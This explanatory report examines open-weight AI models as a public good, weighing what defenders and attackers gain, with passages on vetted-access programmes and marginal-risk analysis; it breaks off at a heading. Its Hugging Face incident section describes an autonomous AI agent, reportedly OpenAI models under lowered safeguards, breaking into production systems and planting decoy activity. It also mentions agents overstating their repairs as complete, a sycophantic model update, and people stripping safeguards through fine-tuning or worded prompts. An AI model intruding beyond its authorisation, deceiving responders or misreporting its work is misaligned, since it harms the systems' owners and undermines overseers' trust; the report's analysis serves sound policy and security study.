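# Open-source AI as a public good in global AI governance: what shared access can and cannot secure

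## What is shared when an AI model is open, and in what sense it is a public good

Open-source AI is the common name for artificial intelligence models that their developers publish for anyone to download, run and change. The name comes from open-source software, whose developers publish its human-readable code so that others can use, study, alter and share it. Hugging Face, the main website for storing and downloading AI models, holds more than three million, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on the company's autumn survey. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, United Nations member states committed themselves to developing open AI models "that benefit society as a whole". *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares that commitment with what has come of it so far. Supporters call such models a public good, and some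 also argue that sharing them makes everybody safer. How well either claim holds depends on what the developer has released, which varies a good deal.

### What a developer can hand over

A modern AI model is a program containing adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, computers run large amounts of text or images through the program and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The final numbers are called the weights. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program for running them has a working model and needs nothing more from the developer. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behavior. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to the conventions of medical notes. It can also remove safeguards, which are measures against harmful use that the developer builds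 in, such as trained refusals.

A model's weights alone show very little about how it was made. Anyone who wants to know which texts shaped it, or to rebuild it without some of them, needs the training data and the training code, including the programs that filtered the data and the settings for each stage. The last item is the licence, which sets out what recipients may do with the files. A developer can release the weights alone under a permissive licence, or a much fuller package under a restrictive one.

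The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, arranges the ways of sharing a model in seven steps. The table uses the same steps, and its example for the last is OLMo, a model from the American research institute AI2.

| What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the developer keeps the model for its own use | Flamingo (Google) |
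| Use through one app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Use from their own software, by sending requests to the model | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| The same, plus fine-tuning through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights to download | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code to download, with limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code to download, without limits on use | OLMo (AI2) |

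A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps, so everyone else can use it only through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever else the developer publishes. An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with weights, code and enough information about the training data for outsiders to study and rebuild the model.

The main practical change comes when the weights become downloadable, because the developer can no longer rely on monitoring use, closing accounts, repairing a fault for every user at once or withdrawing the model. A host such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who saved the files still has the model.

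### The dispute over the word "open"

The Open Source AI Definition sets out the strict sense of "open". The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, released version 1.0 in October 2024 after two years of consultation. It lists four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the data detailed enough that a skilled person could "build a substantially equivalent system".

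The Open Source Initiative deliberately chose to require information about training data, which is a weaker demand than requiring the data themselves. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to critics, it sorts training data by what the law allows. Developers must share whatever they lawfully can, and must explain where to find or buy material that others can obtain. They must describe data that nobody may pass on, such as patient records, in enough detail for a hospital to assemble an equivalent set from its own patients. Some open-source advocates wanted all the data released, since nobody can fully reproduce the model without them. The Initiative replied that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The think tank Open Future raised a different objection in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, which says the definition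 avoids setting a standard for how developers should share weights.

Volunteers tested existing models against the draft definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because parts were missing, their legal terms were incompatible, or both. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different legal terms. Slides for teaching the definition from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices, nevertheless list BLOOM, StarCoder and Falcon as examples of open-source AI without qualification.

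Ordinary usage is even looser. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) states that in AI "open source" mainly means open weights, and the Open Source Initiative's own *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* acknowledges that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Critics call it openwashing when a firm benefits from the open-source label while withholding the parts that outsiders would need to check or rebuild its work. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) counts openwashing among the main ways shared AI can go wrong and credits the diagnosis to Widder and colleagues (2024).

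Decent evidence supports the factual half of the charge. The browser maker Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe that the Initiative asks for. Mozilla prints the Initiative's ten older criteria for software beside this result, so the count is better read as a finding about missing training information than as a formal verdict on each release. A licence can mislead even when nobody lies. Half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's survey carried a licence that the Initiative approves for software, but such a licence only grants permission to use what the developer chose to publish.

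Whether the missing parts matter is more contestable. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that many users want ready-made weights to adapt and would gain little from the rest. That seems right for a clinic that needs to run a model on its own machines, but wrong for an auditor who wants to know what a model learned from, or a ministry that hopes to rebuild the model if its developer loses interest. The experts whom Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed mostly treated openness as a matter of degree, component by component, which is more useful than arguing over the word "open". The word still matters in law, though. Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers are debating whether to exempt open-weight models from reporting duties, and such an exemption would give firms a further reason to claim the label.

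### Two tests for a public good

In economics, "public good" is a technical term that goes back to a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can practically keep people from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. A sandwich is neither, so it is a private good. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom used these two properties to sort goods into four types, and stressed that both properties are matters of degree.

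A weights file fits the definition of a public good about as well as anything does. A download in Nairobi takes nothing from a user in Lima. A licence can bar certain users or purposes, but once copies circulate, it mostly stops people who obey licences. Critics worry about this non-excludability under another name, because if nobody can withhold a file from a small hospital, nobody can withhold it from an extortion gang either. Some of the work around the file is less public than the file itself. Garrido-Merchán points out that hosting, documenting and maintaining shared material use up labour and machines, even though copying does not use up the material.

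The computing power that runs the model fails both tests for a public good. A chip processing one person's request cannot process another's at the same time, and its owner can refuse service or charge for it. Running the largest models is expensive. Small models reduce this problem because people can run them on hardware they already own, though that hardware is still a private good. Mozilla describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

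Expertise is only partly non-rival. Any number of people can use a published guide to fine-tuning, as they can the weights, but an engineer who can follow the guide, notice when the model is wrong and keep the system running has limited hours, and an employer decides how they are spent. In a foreword to the Stinckwich report, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, warns that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach for most people because the data, machines and skills are elsewhere.

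Safety passes both tests for a public good only in some cases. Suppose a volunteer uses an open-weight model to find a flaw in a widely used program, and the program's maintainers repair it. Everyone who installs the update is safer, and no one's protection reduces anyone else's, so this safety is a public good. If a bank uses the same model to harden its own network, most of the benefit stays with the bank and its customers, and some attackers may move on to other targets. And if an attacker finds the flaw before the volunteer does, publishing the model has produced a harm that is as hard to escape as the benefit would have been. Someone has to produce the safety that everyone shares, and publishing a model does not guarantee that anyone will.

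Closed models, by contrast, resemble what economists call a club good, which many people can share without using it up but from which the owner can exclude non-members. Cinemas, toll roads and streaming services are standard examples. A subscription to a closed model works much the same way until the servers get crowded. A restricted-access programme, in which a developer gives a strong closed model only to vetted users such as security teams, is a club with stricter entry requirements. The members of a club can still produce a public good. If a vetted team finds the flaw and the maintainers publish the repair, people who never used the model benefit as much as they would have from the volunteer's discovery. A safety argument for open release therefore has to show what it adds beyond a well-run club.

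### The digital public good standard

United Nations bodies use a similar term, "digital public good", in a different sense, to mean open software, data, content or an AI system that meets a published standard with nine indicators. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT set up in 2019, maintains the standard and a register of the products that meet it. An applicant must show relevance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, an approved open licence, clear ownership, independence from closed components, documentation, a way to import and export non-personal data, compliance with privacy and other laws, use of open standards, and a design that anticipates and prevents harm.

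The register held 241 entries at the start of 2026. Marwala writes in the report's foreword that the Alliance had not formally recognised any AI systems. The body of the report mentions a small number under tentative review in late 2025, delayed by questions about training data and about evidence that they do no harm. An expert group convened by the Alliance and UNICEF recommended judging model releases by whether they conform to the Open Source Initiative's definition, a test that none of Mozilla's sixteen releases would pass.

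Officials of the Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, warn in their foreword that demanding full openness under the standard could invite misuse and so defeat the purpose of the label. But the expert group advised against accepting licences that forbid harmful uses, because nobody can enforce them well enough. Meeting the standard is also different from being a public good in the economist's sense. A popular open-weight model can be non-rival and non-excludable and still fail the standard because it lacks data documentation, while few people may have the means to run an approved tool.

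### How separate efforts add up to safety

Collective safety depends on what many people do, but it is not always the sum of their efforts. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point in a 1983 paper, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. In his best-known example, the residents of a low island each build the stretch of sea wall along their own land. Floodwater comes in over the lowest stretch, so the whole island's safety depends on the resident who builds the least.

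If three organisations put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into security, the protection they get as a group depends on the task. If they are looking for flaws in a program they share, and each finds different ones, total effort counts and protection is 16. If they are all trying to write a repair that everyone can then copy, the best single effort counts and protection is 9. If they are hospitals on one records network, an intruder will get in through the worst-defended one, so the weakest link counts and protection is 2.

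Suppose an open-weight model raises the middle organisation from 5 to 8. The flaw hunt figure then rises from 16 to 19, and the other two figures stay the same.

The case for wide access depends on the kind of problem. When total effort counts, many modest users are worth having, even if none is outstanding. When only the best effort counts, one excellent team with a closed model may do as well as the whole public, so open release helps mainly if the best team is one that no developer would have thought to vet. When the weakest link counts, a free download helps only if the laggard has the machines and staff to use it, and laggards are often short of both. In Hirshleifer's analysis, the temptation to leave the work to others is strongest when a single best effort is enough and mildest when the weakest link counts, because anyone who slacks then lowers their own protection. Real security work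 mixes these cases, sometimes within one incident, as when a lone researcher writes a repair that thousands of organisations then have to install.

### Who publishes the models, and the claim at issue

Most of the leading open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. According to 凤凰网, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models make up most of the most popular models on Hugging Face, and developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen alone. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and that the gap then widened. Western developers, including Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection, released several well-received models in autumn 2026. On some tests, the best open-weight models reach a given score two to five months after the best closed ones. Public bodies also publish models,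 on a smaller scale. For example, a Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Use is heavily concentrated, with about 200 models accounting for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to figures that the Open Source Initiative cites. Anyone may copy an open model, but the supply of new ones still depends on a fairly small number of organisations choosing to publish them.

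Supporters of open models differ in how strongly they claim that openness improves safety. Brookings makes a moderate claim, that open systems can be the foundation for more secure ones because anyone can examine them. Marwala, in UNU's *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us*, a speech from June 2026, sees openness as crucial to whether AI becomes a global public good, but adds that people can also misuse a system that anyone can improve. Neither says how much safety to expect, or for whom. The claim to test is that wide access to capable models leaves people collectively safer than narrower access would.

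## Checking what defenders gain from open models

Finding a flaw in a program helps protect its users only if someone then confirms that the flaw is real, writes a repair that removes it without breaking the program, and gets the repair installed on the machines that run the program. Break-ins require similar work: defenders have to notice the break-in, work out what the intruder touched, close the way in, and replace every stolen password and key. The slowest step limits the protection. If a project's volunteers can repair ten flaws a month, a tool that raises the number of reports from twenty to two hundred only lengthens the queue.

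Closed models can help with all of this too, so the case for open release depends on what downloadable weights add. They have four possible advantages. A team can keep confidential code and logs on its own machines. No provider's filter can block the work. The cost may be lower, because many companies can run the same weights and a team with suitable hardware pays no per-request fees. And no provider or government can take back a copy the team has saved.

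These advantages matter at different steps. Price matters when searching for flaws, which can mean reading millions of lines of code. Confirming a flaw usually means building a small working attack, a request that a closed model's filters tend to block. Confidentiality matters most after a break-in, when the logs are full of credentials. It is less clear how any of the four helps with installation, which depends mostly on staff and on how much downtime an organisation can bear.

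### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case is a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's production systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion through monitoring that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Responders then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, in which the agent had mixed real damage with decoy activity.

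The team first sent the material to leading closed models through the developers' services. It contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their company's own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials it referred to left the company. They used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate the real damage from the decoys. This took hours, while the company says such work usually takes days. OpenAI (2026) later identified the attacker as its own models, which it had been running in an internal test with some safeguards lowered.

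The case is good evidence for two of the four advantages, confidentiality and freedom from refusals, at one step of the response, but weaker evidence for anything broader. Forlini (2026) writes in the Fortune report *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that GLM-5.2 also detected the attack, but the company credits the model only with the log analysis. The time saved is relative to ordinary practice, and nobody knows how a closed model would have done if the filters had let the requests through.

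Hugging Face might well have been able to use a closed model on better terms. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published two months before the break-in, describes a programme that reduces refusals for vetted security teams doing work such as malware analysis. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the incident. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have met fewer refusals, but it would still have had to send its logs to an outside firm.

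Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves, but says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in Forlini's report, calling open source the fastest way to get these capabilities to all defenders, including small ones. His company's business depends on open models, which doesn't make his argument wrong. But the incident gives little support to his claim about small defenders, because Hugging Face had engineers who knew how to run a large model and the machines to run it on. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a firm without a large AI server could do anything comparable.

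### How well open models investigate

A single incident is not enough to compare open and closed models when both are allowed to work. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested both kinds on two sets of exercises, using the same software and the same kinds of spending limit. The attack exercises came from Cybench, a collection of 39 puzzles in which the model has to break into a practice system or crack a code to find a hidden string of text. The defensive exercise was a public training set from the software company Splunk. It contains the logs of a fictional company that suffered a defaced website and a ransomware infection, with 31 scored questions about what happened. Each model tried every item three times. The table gives some of the results, with refusals counted as failures in the attack exercises.

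| Model | Weights | Attack exercises solved | Investigation points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before account verification | Closed | 9.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after account verification | Closed | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | Open | 86.4% | 73.0% |
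| GLM-5.2 | Open | 73.5% | 68.2% |

The best open model, Kimi K3, scored within seven points of the best closed one on the investigation. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used, was about 26 points behind but was still useful in July because the stronger models refused the job.

Refusals were much rarer in the investigation than in the attack exercises. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack puzzles, but refusals affected only 5 of its 93 attempts at the investigation questions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the attack attempts and none of the investigation ones. So hosted models do not generally refuse defensive work. Hugging Face probably had trouble because its staff were submitting real attack code in bulk, which a training exercise with tidy questions does not require.

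After the researchers' account passed the first level of OpenAI's identity checks, the share of attack puzzles GPT-5.6 Sol solved rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, while its investigation score fell. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute either change to the checks alone, because the tests were run on different dates and the service behind the model may also have changed. Still, the rise in the attack score suggests that vetting can remove most refusals of this sort.

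Claude Opus 4.8 cost $2.98 per thousand investigation points and DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $5.79, even though DeepSeek's model is far cheaper per word. DeepSeek's model made 4,450 searches and other tool calls, while Opus made 603. Doubling the DeepSeek model's spending limit raised its score by less than one point. In the attack puzzles, however, the same model solved more with a larger budget, and at $1.45 per solved puzzle it cost less than half as much as Opus. A defender who chooses an open model for its low price should therefore measure the cost of a finished investigation, including the analyst's time, which these figures leave out.

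The Splunk exercise is old and public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without access to any logs. The researchers' controls for prior exposure covered six closed models, so part of the gap between closed and open models may come from differences in how much they memorized. The scores are not reliable estimates of success rates in real incidents.

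### Finding flaws with small models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that can find unknown flaws in software and build attacks on them. The company gave it only to selected partners. This set off an argument about whether open models could do the same work. The answer matters to defenders outside the programme, who had to use something else.

AISLE, a company that sells security tools, said they largely could. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its researchers took a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system and showed the relevant piece of code to eight models. All eight spotted the flaw. One of them uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

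But the test left out much of the work of finding unknown flaws. A researcher has to choose which few lines to examine among perhaps millions, and AISLE had already done that for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that many people cited the result as if anyone could find the same flaws by pointing a cheap model at a large program.

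AISLE answered part of this objection with a second experiment. Its *System Over Model* describes a simple tool, published for anyone to use, that scans whole codebases using small models. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of the new bugs it found. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, reports a similar experience from an independent researcher. A workflow built on the researcher's own open-source framework found previously unknown flaws in basic software, both with closed Claude models and with GLM-5.1, an open one. The researcher concludes that much of the ability lies in the surrounding software, which divides up the task and checks the results.

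That conclusion is probably too strong. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its partner programme, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The two searches may also have differed in effort, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain by effort alone. Open models can clearly find real, new flaws, but a team that wants to find as many as possible still has reason to want the strongest model it can get.

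A weaker model can still be worth running, because defenders can run it many times. *Needles and haystacks*, from Semgrep, another security company, points out that an open model that needs ten tries to find a flaw still makes financial sense if each try costs a tenth as much. The saving disappears if every try also produces false alarms that a person has to read. As long as false alarms stay manageable, the total effort put into searching matters, which favours wide access.

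### Writing repairs that hold

The largest public trial of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 semifinal teams reached the final, with systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. There, the systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each competition task cost about $152.

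The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these flaws and 11 repairs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the competition's records and the teams' code, counts 25 flaws and 12 repairs.

Supporters of open source sometimes cite the Challenge because DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open-source software, but the models those systems used were mostly closed. Zhang and colleagues report that two teams fine-tuned open models and only one used them in the final. Closed models were the safer choice for teams trying to win, and their developers had donated credits for using them. The Challenge is therefore strong evidence that AI can repair software but very weak evidence about open weights. The published systems are also hard for small teams to adopt. The finalists built them for clusters of rented computers, with $85,000 of computing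 and $50,000 of model use available to each team, whereas an individual maintainer needs something that runs on one machine.

Even a repair that passes every automatic test may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two fairly simple repair agents, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, proof of each planted flaw. Two people then checked the repairs that compiled, stopped the known attack and passed the program's own tests. They rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some repairs stopped an endless loop by setting an arbitrary limit without fixing the cause. Another stopped a crash in an image library but made the colours wrong at the edges. The checking took two person-weeks, which the $152 does not include.

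Newer models have not solved this problem. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on five software targets whose flaws had no published solutions, so the models could not look up the answers. Each system had up to three hours per task. Repairs earned a score between 0 and 1 and had to leave the software working. GLM-5.3, a newer model in the series that Hugging Face used, had the highest average, 0.315. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.233, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.217 and Kimi K3 scored 0.130. On the matching attack tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 0.593 and Opus 5 scored 0.600, but attack and repair scores use different criteria and are not directly comparable.

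With only nine or ten task averages per system, GLM-5.3's lead could easily be luck. Still, the result suggests that a defender loses little repair quality by choosing a good open model. But all the systems scored low, and the agents' assessments of their own work were unreliable. Nine of the twelve repairs in the audited sample that agents had described as complete got less than full marks.

In a separate experiment, Heldt and colleagues let an attacking agent read each repair and respond to it. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, though a repair that broke the program also counted as a loss for the defender. In an earlier study, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), defending agents patched 54.3% of their targets while attacking agents broke into 28.3%, but the defenders' lead vanished once they also had to keep the service running. People who depend on a program need it both repaired and running,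 so any model, open or closed, should be judged by the stricter measure.

### What vetted access has fixed

Restricted-access programmes are the main alternative to open release for defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, which build or maintain software that much of the internet relies on. Anthropic reports that the partners used the Mythos Preview model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. The company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and readers can follow flaws from discovery to repair in its published figures as of 22 May 2026.

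Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in those projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had by then reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the second complaint, though Anthropic has an ordinary reason for secrecy, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The low number of fixes was partly due to timing, because maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and the count came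 early in that period. Anthropic concedes that the number also reflects a shortage of people. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes.

Over three weeks in the same spring, business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. Anthropic attributes the difference to who owned the code. A company can change its own software straight away, while an open-source repair usually has to wait for a volunteer. Wider access may therefore not fix the problem, because the volunteers' queue gets longer if thousands more people search shared programs with open models and report what they find. Open models would help more if maintainers used them to sort incoming reports and draft repairs, or if the people who found a flaw also sent in a repair that somebody had checked. OpenAI supports work of this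 kind on open-source software through Patch the Planet, an initiative run with the security firm Trail of Bits (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*).

Anthropic writes that repairs often take a long time to reach users, and it urges organisations to test and install updates faster. It also recommends measures that don't depend on any particular update, such as safer default settings, a second login step and thorough logs. A hospital could use an open-weight model to check an update against its own systems without showing their layout to an outsider. This would be a real benefit, but the hospital would need someone on staff who can run the model and has permission to restart the machines.

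### Who gets in and who is left out

In June 2026 Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million. This choice is sensible if a developer can admit only a few hundred, because a repair at one large supplier protects all its customers. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and the programme had reached only about 200 by then.

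OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, is open to more applicants and has two tiers. Under rules posted by November 2026, an individual can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, with a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, also covers practice attacks and gives access to specialised security models, but only approved organisations can apply. OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard refusals for Blue members, so an independent researcher who has passed every check may still be unable to use the best model for the work.

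The rules also bar members from extending their access to customers or other outsiders, and direct anyone who wants to offer such a service to a separate partner programme. This particularly affects small organisations, many of which hire contractors for security. No purchase or contract guarantees admission either.

Some researchers think defenders need more attacking ability than these programmes allow, under tighter control. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders can predict attacks only by practising them with capable AI agents. They would confine those agents to closed, audited test networks and pass the findings to agents that can only defend. They expect access controls to fail once comparable models are widely available, so they see this arrangement as a way to get ahead of attackers. Most defenders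 would have to wait for someone else's findings, as they do under Glasswing.

Membership can also end suddenly. Forlini recalls that in June 2026 the American government used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A saved open-weight model can't be cut off this way, so it is a useful backup even for a team that normally uses a stronger model.

The value of open weights to a defender depends on what else it can get. Cisco belongs to Glasswing and works with OpenAI, so an open model mainly offers it confidentiality and a backup. A regional hospital's security contractor may have no place in either programme, and closed models may refuse its requests just when it needs to examine an attack. An open model could be far more useful to that contractor than to Cisco, if the contractor has set it up and tested it before the attack.

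## Estimating what attackers gain that they did not already have

An extortion gang can benefit from a downloaded model for the same reasons as a hospital's security contractor. It can work in private, and no provider can block its requests or close its account. But the gang may already have other open models, ways around the filters on closed ones, a search engine and years of practice. A decision about release should depend on how much the new model adds to these resources. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this addition the marginal risk.

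### Why a release is hard to correct

Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, and someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the separate filters that closed services use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. Once someone shares an altered model, others can download it without having the skill to make it themselves.

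The developer cannot monitor use or ban accounts either. A company that runs the model for customers may monitor them, but this doesn't affect people who run it on their own machines.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published that August and that people now download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering it but could not recall the copies. Users also keep finding ways to make a model more capable, through extra training or better software around it, and these methods work on copies already in circulation. A test on the day of release may therefore understate what the model will eventually help people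 do.

People get round closed models' refusals with carefully worded prompts, and some developers let customers fine-tune the models, which can weaken their safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want analysts to compare an open release with closed models as they work in practice.

### The six steps of the marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues based their framework on threat modelling, a method from computer security. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then assesses how much of this harm already happens without open models, and what already limits it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how easily people could defend against the added harm, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

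An experiment in which a model writes convincing phishing emails tailored to their victims identifies a threat. But it does little to measure marginal risk unless it also considers the filters that email services already run, which may stop machine-written phishing emails as readily as human-written ones.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against the six steps and found only one complete. The other six studies may have been right about the danger, but they did not show that open models increased it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not compare added harm with the benefits of a release and cannot account for harms that nobody has thought of.

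A model that adds nothing for a state laboratory may add a good deal for an amateur, so a risk estimate should describe the attacker carefully. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers often leave this description implicit. Two developers who report "low marginal risk" may therefore have different attackers in mind. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time.

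### Sexual abuse imagery

The one complete study, *Generative ML and CSAM* by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023), dealt with computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kapoor and colleagues themselves analysed the related case of sexual images of adults altered or made without their consent. Perpetrators include individuals targeting someone they know and groups organised on platforms such as Telegram.

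Attackers could make sexualised images before today's open models existed. They had long used Photoshop, and users of an earlier, cruder Telegram bot made more than 100,000 such images of women. Defences also existed already. Many countries punish the distribution of child abuse images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of intimate images across platforms. Platforms also compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, but this does not catch newly generated ones.

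Open image models made synthetic abuse images much easier to produce. Someone with technical skill can adapt a model to depict a particular person, and people without that skill can then use the adapted model. Closed image services can block many of these requests, but users of open models can easily bypass similar restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues report that Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied, but that most of those images came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open models. Three years later, Casper and colleagues describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material.

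Some of the added harm falls on children who have already been abused, because offenders can train a model on their likeness and produce new images. Investigators also have more material to sort through when they are looking for a real child in danger. Offenders who hold real photographs can claim that the photographs are AI-generated.

Defence is difficult because many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues see no realistic way to stop the general models from spreading, but they think it is feasible to act against the specialised versions built for abuse and against the distribution of the images. Casper and colleagues note, however, that hosting platforms struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

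Bengio and colleagues consider AI-generated intimate imagery well documented but find that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. There is still strong evidence that open image models as a group have worsened the problem. The effect of one further release is much harder to estimate, because older models will remain in use whatever the next developer decides.

### Biological weapons before 2025

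For biological weapons, the evidence in the debate comes from knowledge tests, computer exercises and small trials with volunteers. Most assume an untrained attacker who wants to produce a known agent.

Much of the information an attacker would need about dangerous pathogens is public. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to such information compared with the internet. An attacker would also have to obtain controlled materials and do demanding laboratory work. The tests that Kapoor and colleagues criticised showed that models could answer questions about dangerous pathogens accurately, but did not show that attackers lacked this information.

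That was a fair criticism of models from 2023, but it may not hold for later ones. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT Agent, a closed product. For gpt-oss, it needed another way to judge the risk because anyone could remove the safeguards after release.

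### OpenAI's worst-case test

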